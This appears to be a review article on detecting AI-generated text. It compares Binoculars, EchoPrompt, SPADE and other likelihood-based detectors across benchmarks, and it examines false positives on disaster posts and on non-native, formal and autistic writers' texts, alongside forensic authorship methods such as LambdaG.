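The two models in the best pair still differed slightly, however. Using the same Falcon model in both roles worked nearly as well as the standard pair on three datasets. The researchers also started with two copies of Falcon-7B and trained one to follow instructions. Detection improved almost steadily with further training, and the finished Falcon-7B-Instruct did best. This is probably because chatbot prose is especially predictable to the tuned model, while the base model's more varied predictions keep the expected loss high.

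A threshold chosen for one pair of models does not suit another. Zhou and Zhan chose thresholds to flag at most 5% of the human-written disaster posts in their calibration data, which required 0.88 for the Falcon models, 0.97 for a Mistral pair and 1.12 for a Gemma pair. Applying Falcon's threshold of 0.901 to scores from other models would give an unknown false-positive rate.

### The 2024 results

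Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on stories, news articles and student essays written by ChatGPT (the chat versions of GPT-3.5), with equal numbers of human texts. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's texts that each score detected at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| Score | Stories | News | Student essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss, Falcon | 86% | 65% | 78% |
| Cross-perplexity alone, Falcon | 56% | 4% | 25% |
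| Binoculars, Falcon | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars, Llama | 95% | 99% | 99% |

Binoculars detected over 90% of the ChatGPT text in every case, without training on any labeled examples. It also did better than GPTZero and the open detector Ghostbuster, whose developers had tuned them to recognize ChatGPT. Raw loss alone detected ChatGPT fairly well on these datasets, and dividing it by the cross-perplexity helped most on news.

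The researchers created six more test sets by giving Llama 2 and Falcon the first 50 tokens of news articles and medical papers and collecting the continuations. With the Falcon pair, Binoculars detected more than 90% of machine texts on seven of the nine reference sets at the same false-positive rate. On the other two, it detected 73% and 23%, although the AUC was above 0.997 on both. With one of the Llama pairs, it detected only 0.3% on one set, even though the AUC was above 0.996.

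Such large differences are possible because one or two unusual human texts can determine the threshold when the false-positive rate is this low. The news test had 2,500 human articles, and 0.01% of that is a quarter of an article, so no human article in the test crossed the threshold. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, zero errors in 2,500 articles would be consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.12%, twelve times the stated rate.

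Longer texts were easier to detect, and Binoculars' advantage over Ghostbuster was clearest when few tokens were available. Most of the tests used up to 512 tokens per document, far more than a typical social media post contains.

How much machine text Binoculars missed depended more on the language than on the writing style. When Hans and colleagues told a Llama 2 chatbot to write like a pirate, the share of texts that Binoculars missed rose by only 1 percentage point. In tests on four languages, including Urdu and Bulgarian, it missed much of the machine text, which the researchers attribute to Falcon's weakness in those languages.

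The same paper contains an early sign that success with one generator might not carry over to its successors. On an existing collection of answers to varied instructions, Binoculars detected 92% of GPT-3's answers and 90% of GPT-4's. In March 2024, the researchers obtained new answers to instructions from that collection. Binoculars detected 125 of 129 answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, but only 54 of 129 from the GPT-4 version available at the time. The researchers do not explain the drop, but changes to GPT-4 since the earlier answers were collected may have contributed.

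### The choice of models in 2026 tests

*SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) tested Binoculars with three sets of models on EvoBench, which covers six families of generators, and on a subset of RAID that covers seven instruction-tuned models. The table compares the AUC of raw loss with that of Binoculars. The last column gives Binoculars' true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Benchmark and models | Raw loss | Binoculars | TPR at 5% FPR |
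|---|---|---|---|
| EvoBench, Falcon-7B | 0.720 | 0.823 | 52.3% |
| EvoBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.754 | 0.860 | 56.9% |
| EvoBench, Qwen3-8B | 0.820 | 0.732 | 33.4% |
| RAID, Falcon-7B | 0.751 | 0.893 | 67.5% |
| RAID, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.749 | 0.895 | 70.1% |
| RAID, Qwen3-8B | 0.781 | 0.719 | 37.1% |

With Falcon or Llama, the correction for difficulty still helps considerably. With Qwen3, the newest of the three, Binoculars does worse than raw loss by AUC. The texts are the same in each comparison, so newer generators cannot explain this drop. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's training as a hybrid model, tuned both to reason and to follow instructions, may have changed the probability patterns that Binoculars depends on, but they did not test this. A stronger or more recent model is evidently not always a better baseline.

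Even the better pairs perform much worse than in the 2024 results. With Llama-3.1-8B, Binoculars missed about 30% of the machine texts on RAID and 43% on EvoBench, at a false-positive rate 500 times higher than the one Hans and colleagues used. RAID dates from 2024, so much of the difference probably comes from the wider variety of generators and types of text.

Results also varied greatly between types of text. With Qwen3 on RAID, the AUC was 0.807 for scientific abstracts but only 0.538 for recipes. Binoculars' AUC with Qwen3 on EvoBench's creative writing fell from 0.828 to 0.787 when Jiang and colleagues cut the texts to 75 tokens.

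### Newer detectors that compare likelihoods

*Once a Response, Always a Response* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested Binoculars with a base and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. Binoculars had an AUC between 0.919 and 0.931 on three parts of DetectRL, a benchmark that varies the subject, the generator and attempts to evade detection. Its AUC was 0.896 on the RealDet benchmark and 0.837 on the RAID benchmark. The average over the five tests was 0.901, well above the 0.804 for raw likelihood and slightly above the 0.896 for Fast-DetectGPT.

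The researchers attribute the weakness of such detectors to the missing prompt. A chatbot writes in response to a request, but the detector scores its answer as if it were free-standing text. Cross-perplexity corrects for this only indirectly, since the two models don't have the request either. Their own detector, EchoPrompt, therefore puts a general introduction before the text, stating that an AI assistant wrote what follows in response to a user. Its score is:

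score = average over j of [log P_tuned(x_j given the introduction and preceding tokens) − log P_base(x_j given the preceding tokens)]

EchoPrompt is a difference score, so it returns to the likelihood ratio between two models, using the base model to represent human writing. Its average AUC was 0.956. IRM, an earlier detector that also computes its score from the base and tuned models, reached 0.949, so most of the improvement over Binoculars was available without EchoPrompt's introduction.

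The introduction mattered more when false positives had to be rare. At a 1% false-positive rate, EchoPrompt detected 81.9% of machine texts on average, compared with 73.1% for IRM.

Jiang and colleagues' detector, SPADE, also uses a likelihood ratio, but it learns the two hypotheses from labeled texts. The researchers leave the language model unchanged and train two "soft prompts", sequences of numerical vectors placed before a text. They train one prompt to make machine texts more probable and the other to make human texts more probable. SPADE then takes the log-probability of a text after the machine prompt and subtracts its log-probability after the human prompt.

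With Qwen3, SPADE had an AUC of 0.977 on EvoBench and 0.957 on RAID, two benchmarks separate from its training data, and scored far above Binoculars. But with Falcon on RAID, the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.897 for SPADE and 0.893 for Binoculars, and Binoculars detected slightly more machine-written texts at a 5% false-positive rate. Binoculars is also easier to set up for a new pair of models, since it needs labeled texts only to choose a threshold.

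### Disaster posts

The worst results come from short social media posts. Zhou and Zhan wanted to know whether detectors could keep invented reports out of the information that rescue teams use during disasters. They assembled 3,000 human posts about earthquakes, hurricanes and other disasters, and made three further versions of each:

- the human post after a language model had corrected only its spelling, grammar and punctuation
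- a new post that a Qwen2.5 model wrote from a list of the original's facts
- the same machine-written post with an emotional phrase added.

They counted the original and corrected posts as human and the others as machine-written. Before generating the posts, they fine-tuned the Qwen model to write realistic disaster posts.

Binoculars did no better than chance with any of the five model pairs they tried.

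| Model pair | AUC |
|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.492 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3 | 0.451 |
| Mistral | 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.417 |

Binoculars flagged 1.8% of the machine-written posts and 1.4% of the human ones at the stricter threshold of about 0.854 that comes with the released Falcon program. Choosing a new threshold on separate disaster posts raised these figures to only 3.2% and 2.5%. A looser threshold, which best balanced the two kinds of error for the Qwen pair in the calibration data, flagged 87.5% of the machine-written posts in the main test but also 92.1% of the human ones.

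The Qwen2.5 pair scored worst even though a Qwen2.5 model had written the posts. Fine-tuning may have shifted the generator's word choices away from those the original models rate as likely. With the Llama pair, the machine-written factual posts averaged 1.25, slightly higher than the 1.21 for the original human posts. Both averages are well above 1, so neither group showed the predictable wording that Binoculars is designed to detect.

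Zhou and Zhan point to the length and style of the posts, which are often only a sentence or two long and full of place names, hashtags and abbreviations. The capybara problem is probably also worse here. Much of the wording in a post about a particular earthquake consists of names and numbers from the prompt, which leaves little other text to show the generator's habits. The test is also unusually hard because the human and machine versions report the same facts. In 7% of the sets, the corrected human post and the machine-written factual post were identical, so no detector could have told them apart.

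### Newer generators

Most of these benchmarks do not test the latest commercial models. In *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) generated new texts with several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models and concluded that Binoculars fails on the newer ones. David also found that detectors with a high AUC can have a true-positive rate close to zero at low false-positive rates, and that many tests use too few human texts to measure low false-positive rates reliably.

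Hans and colleagues had suggested that Binoculars could recognize unfamiliar generators because language models share nearly the same architecture and much of their training data. David's result suggests that this similarity isn't enough when developers change how their models choose words. Users can also change those choices through the prompt. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) gave models human texts as examples to follow, and many existing detectors struggled with the resulting texts. David recommends continually recalibrating detectors for the models in use. For Binoculars, a new threshold can control the false-positive rate, but it can't separate human from machine text if their scores no longer differ.

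## Formal and non-native human writing flagged as machine text

A detection threshold that flags only 1% of human news articles may flag a much larger share of essays by students writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on human-written essays. They used 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

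Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. The researchers suspected that a limited vocabulary made them easy to predict, so they had ChatGPT change the word choices in both sets.

| Essays | Instruction to ChatGPT | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | Make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American | Simplify the word choices, as if by a non-native speaker | 5.2% | 56.7% |

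After ChatGPT edited the essays, perplexity rose in the TOEFL essays and fell in the American ones. Some of the flags on the simplified American essays may have been correct, since those essays contained ChatGPT's own words. The TOEFL result is stronger evidence because the detectors flagged fewer of those essays after the edits, even though they too contained ChatGPT's words.

These rates are for detectors from 2023, most of which relied on GPT-2. The samples were small, and the two groups of writers probably differed in age and subject as well as in native language. But Liang and colleagues also found a difference among experts, in 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from non-English-speaking countries had significantly lower perplexity, even after the researchers controlled for review ratings.

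### A likelihood ratio without its denominator

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, a preprint by a single author, argues that formal writers are now the most exposed group and gives a mathematical reason. The likelihood ratio for detection compares two probabilities of the same text:

ratio = P(x | machine) ÷ P(x | human)

A score based only on predictability approximates the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the text under some language model, and omits the denominator. Formal prose is probable under a language model, but it is also probable among people who write formally, and only the denominator accounts for that.

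Suppose a formal essay and a casual post, both written by people, have losses of 2.4 and 3.4 under a machine model. The essay's lower loss makes it look far more like machine text. If a good model of human writing has losses of 2.3 and 3.2 on the same texts, subtracting the machine model's losses from these gives scores of −0.1 and −0.2. Both scores favor a human author, and they differ by only 0.1, compared with 1.0 for the machine model's losses.

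Smirnov tested several scores on only human-written texts. The AUC here is the probability that a score ranks a random formal text as more machine-like than a random informal one, so the ideal value is 0.5.

| Score | AUC, formal above informal |
|---|---|
| Log-rank (how high each token stands in the model's ranking) | 0.907 |
| Share of tokens that were the model's top prediction | 0.870 |
| Raw loss | 0.675 |
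| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

The three scores without a baseline all ranked formal writing as more machine-like. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which compare the loss with the loss expected of a machine, did not. Binoculars was close to neutral. Fast-DetectGPT was about as far from 0.5 as the raw loss, but in the other direction, so it may wrongly flag informal writers instead. Smirnov treats it only as free of the bias against formal writers.

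### Restoring the denominator in steps

If the missing denominator causes the bias, adding it back gradually should reduce the bias gradually. Smirnov began with the log-probability alone and increased the correction in steps until the score matched Fast-DetectGPT. The AUC for ranking formal student essays above informal writing fell from 0.78 to 0.51. The bias fell at every step with all three sizes of GPT-2 tested. These endpoints differ from the table's 0.675 and 0.328, probably because the models or the texts differed, so the size of the bias depends on more than the formula.

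The experiment supports correcting for difficulty, but Fast-DetectGPT's baseline contains no information about how people write. The preprint calls this baseline a "model-implied" human denominator, which overstates its connection to human writing.

A second experiment used an actual model of human writing. Smirnov fine-tuned GPT-2 on a broad collection of human text and used its probability as the denominator. A score of this kind has the form:

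score = log P_reference(x) − w × log P_human(x)

The score is the log-probability alone when w is 0, and the log-likelihood ratio between the two models when w is 1. Adding the denominator raised the AUC from 0.838 to 0.992 for separating machine text from *New York Times* articles, and from 0.805 to 0.907 for separating it from formal student essays, which the model had not trained on. However, both improved figures are for the weight that worked best, and finding that weight for new kinds of writing would need labeled examples.

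### Whether fairness costs detection

Most of the preprint concerns classifiers trained on labeled human and machine texts. Its main example, based on the language model ELECTRA, flagged 33.5% of *New York Times* articles and 70% of formal student essays at its default threshold. It flagged 40% of the essays at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, and 5.5% at a threshold that caught 90% of machine text from familiar sources. At a threshold that caught 90% of the text from generators absent from its training data, it flagged 69% of formal human writing from other collections.

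Smirnov concludes that fairness to formal writers and detection of unfamiliar generators trade off against each other. On this account, a classifier can recognize a new generator only by how typical the text is, and formal human writing is also typical. In the preprint, matching human and machine texts on the classifier's internal measure of typicality lowered the AUC on unfamiliar generators from 0.85 to 0.58, while matching them on perplexity under a separate language model lowered it only to 0.83. The missing-denominator formula therefore applies directly to loss-based scores but only by analogy to trained classifiers.

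The broadest evidence for the trade-off is a comparison of 56 deployed detectors, in which fairness and detection of unfamiliar generators had a rank correlation of −0.85. But the analysis excluded 20 detectors that were weak on both measures, which by itself creates a negative correlation. If two measures were unrelated and evenly spread, removing every case below the midpoint on both would produce a rank correlation of about −0.33. The reported correlation is much stronger, so the exclusion probably doesn't account for all of it, but it exaggerates the trade-off.

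The preprint also reports that no detector was both fair and general. That finding depends on a narrow margin, because one detector had an AUC of 0.995 on unfamiliar generators and a fairness score of 0.4955, just short of the apparent cutoff of 0.5.

Binoculars is a useful test of the claimed trade-off because it was nearly neutral between formal and informal writers. If it also detects unfamiliar generators well, the trade-off is not general. In one passage, Smirnov says that a simple classifier with an AUC of 0.893 on unfamiliar generators "matches" Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which would make Binoculars a counterexample. In another, Binoculars catches only 15.9% of text from such generators, while a trained classifier catches 96.6% at the same false-positive rate. Both can be true, since a detector with a high AUC can miss most machine text at a strict threshold, but then whether the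 trade-off holds depends on the measure.

The tests that Jiang, Schwab and Li ran for SPADE also count against a general trade-off between reducing the bias against formal writers and improving detection. On EvoBench, one of Smirnov's sources of unfamiliar generators, Binoculars, which corrects for difficulty, had a higher AUC than raw loss with Falcon or Llama models and a lower one only with Qwen3.

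Smirnov reports another exception, in which adding a few dozen formal human texts to the simple classifier's training data removed its bias against such texts without making it worse on text from unfamiliar generators. The trade-off thus seems to hold for classifiers trained without examples of the formal writing in question, a narrower claim than the preprint's title suggests.

### Czech essays and the effect of errors

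Non-native writing is not always easier to predict than native writing. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech, using a small Llama model to measure the loss. They also applied the model to the English essays from 2023.

| Essays | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech, advanced writers | 2.97 | 2.85 |
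| English, from Liang and colleagues | 2.50 | 2.99 |

A limited vocabulary lowers the loss, while grammar and spelling errors raise it, because a misspelled word breaks into improbable tokens. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that errors have the larger effect in Czech because its many word endings give learners more chances to make them. The difference between the advanced groups, which had only 29 essays each, was not significant.

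The researchers then tested three kinds of detector on the Czech essays and found no consistent bias against non-native writers. Plagramme, a commercial detector, flagged 2% of the non-native essays and 1% of the native ones. On the English essays from 2023, it still flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is well below the 2023 average. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with the loss, so predictability does not explain the remaining gap.

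Formatting can also create a false difference between groups. One classifier the researchers trained correctly classified 71.6% of the native schoolchildren's essays. Those files contained an unusual character, the non-breaking space. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, accuracy fell to 42.4%, below the 52.4% for non-native essays.

Genre has a much larger effect in the same data. In the main Czech collection, text by GPT-4o had an average loss of 2.14, and human text, mostly from newspapers and magazines, had 3.30. A threshold of 2.72, halfway between them, would separate the two well. The last column estimates how much of each kind of human writing that threshold would flag, using the reported means and standard deviations and assuming normally distributed losses.

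| Human writing | Average loss | Estimated share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main collection | 3.30 | 2% |
| Non-native essays | 3.48 | 9% |
| Native schoolchildren's essays | 3.19 | 17% |
| Online news | 2.82 | 39% |
| Thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT | 2.34 | 85% |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 86% |

This fits Smirnov's argument that formal writing is at greater risk of being flagged than non-native writing. But the risk also depends on the detector. Plagramme flagged 4% of the thesis abstracts, while the researchers' own word-frequency classifier flagged 80%.

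### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Comparisons between groups of writers mix the effects of language skill with those of age, subject and genre. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing two versions of each document, a non-native writer's original and a professional editor's corrected version. They had 135,389 such pairs, mostly academic papers and application essays. The table covers the documents from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as free of modern machine text.

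| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa (classifier) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MAGE (classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The differences between detectors are less informative than they appear, because Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them, without testing any machine-written documents. The 99.8% rate for log-likelihood may be due more to the conversion than to log-likelihood itself. Binoculars' rate of zero could mean that its threshold was too strict to flag anything. In Zhou and Zhan's tests on disaster posts, Binoculars flagged few human posts but also hardly any machine-written ones.

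Changes within pairs are better evidence because the author and content stay the same. Editing made Fast-DetectGPT flag more documents and MAGE flag fewer, so polished English can make a document more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector. For most detectors, heavier editing was associated with a larger change in the score, though the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation.

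Hans and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on Binoculars, using essays by English learners from the website EssayForum. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of the essays both before and after grammar correction. By contrast, Smirnov found that a trained classifier's estimate that a non-native essay was machine-written rose by 0.15 to 0.21 after light grammar correction. The Binoculars result is encouraging, but it shows only that correcting errors made little difference. The test did not include native writers or very formal prose.

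### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics report being falsely accused of using AI and suspect that detectors mistake their style for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested this in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, using about 60,000 Reddit posts. They compared posts from 13 forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums on similar subjects, using a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize GPT-2's output.

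The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It was more likely to flag shorter posts, and the posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, so the researchers repeated the test with exactly 300 words from each post. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the autism forums after adjustment for several features of the text.

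Low perplexity can't explain this difference, because perplexity was about equal in the two groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the autism forums. The study can't establish that autism explains it either, because Chambers and Kelley used the forum to infer who was autistic, and the forums may differ in subject and style. They also tested only one old detector.

The kind of writing seems to matter far more than the difference between these two groups. Park and colleagues used a RoBERTa classifier from the same OpenAI release, and it flagged 93.1% of the unedited manuscripts, compared with fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts. Both studies used a threshold of 0.5.

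### Choosing the human population

Schnell doubts that human writing has a single distribution and instead uses one family of distributions for human writing and another for machine text. A general-purpose detector would have to work for every plausible pair of a human and a machine distribution, and good results for one pair are little evidence that it works for the others.

The choice of human distribution affects verdicts even when the machine model stays the same. Suppose one model of human writing is trained on online posts and another on student essays. Each score is the human model's loss minus the machine model's loss, so a high score suggests machine authorship.

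| Text | Machine model's loss | Posts model's loss | Essays model's loss | Score with posts | Score with essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal essay by a student | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Casual post by a person | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Machine-written essay | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the posts model wrongly flags the student's writing as machine text, and the essays model wrongly flags the casual post. Both models correctly flag the machine-written essay. Switching models moves the error from one group of writers to the other because each model predicts the other group's writing poorly.

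Smirnov observed this kind of shift in trained classifiers, for which the human population is the human texts in the training data. At a threshold that caught 90% of the text from unfamiliar generators, the classifier flagged 68% of formal student essays. Adding formal student essays to the training data as human examples lowered that rate to 42%, while adding only essays by non-native writers raised it to 72%. With both groups added, the classifier flagged 50% of the formal essays and 17% of the non-native ones. A more aggressive adjustment lowered the rate for formal essays to 14% but raised the rate for non-native essays to 80%.

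Choosing one population openly can work well when everyone writes under the same conditions. Schnell cites a 2024 study by Jiang, Hao and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. They reported that the detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native writers. The result applies to that test and those generators, so a school could not assume the same error rates for its homework essays.

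In many detectors, the choice of population is hard to see. Neither raw loss nor Binoculars includes a model of human writing, so only the texts used to set the threshold determine the population.

### Forensic authorship comparison

Forensic linguists face a similar problem when they ask whether a suspect wrote an anonymous letter. Similarity to the suspect's writing proves little if many other people write the same way. They therefore use a likelihood ratio that compares the suspect with a relevant population, which the analyst has to specify.

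Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, do this with a method called LambdaG. It compares the probability of a text under a model of the suspect's grammar with its probability under models of other people's grammar. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) sets out the algorithm, which has four steps:

1. Replace content words with their parts of speech in all the texts, so that "the committee rejected the proposal" becomes "the noun verb the noun".
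2. Train a small language model, which predicts each token from the few before it, on the suspect's known writing.
3. Train several more models of the same kind on random samples of writing from the reference population.
4. For each token of the disputed text, compute the log-ratio of the suspect's model to each reference model, average these log-ratios, and add up the averages.

With r reference models, the score is:

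λ_G = sum over j of (1/r) × sum over i of log [P_suspect(t_j) ÷ P_i(t_j)]

Here t_j is a token of the disputed text, P_i is the probability under reference model i, and all the probabilities depend on the preceding tokens. A positive score favors the suspect.

Suppose the suspect's model gives "which" a probability of 0.10 at some point in the text, and three reference models give it 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. The log-ratios are 1.61, 0.92 and 0.69, so the token adds their average, 1.07, to the score. A construction that is common in both the suspect's writing and the population's adds almost nothing, however predictable it is. A detector that uses only the loss would count each one as evidence of machine authorship.

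Replacing the content words also removes errors caused by a shared topic. If the suspect's known letters and the disputed letter are both about grief therapy, an ordinary model would rate them as similar whoever wrote them. Nini and colleagues note that even a four-character sequence such as "f th" can reflect either grammar ("if the") or topic ("grief therapy").

Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with seven other methods on twelve datasets, including several methods based on neural networks, and report that it performed better overall. Small changes in the reference population had little effect on the results.

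Comparing a text against the wrong kind of reference texts can still make the result unreliable. Nini and colleagues cite Halvani's tests of an older approach, the Impostors Method, which checks whether a disputed text is consistently more similar to the suspect's writing than to other people's. On chat logs, its accuracy was 0.92 when the other people's texts were also chat logs. It fell to 0.74 with blogs and to 0.54, barely above chance, with business emails or academic articles.
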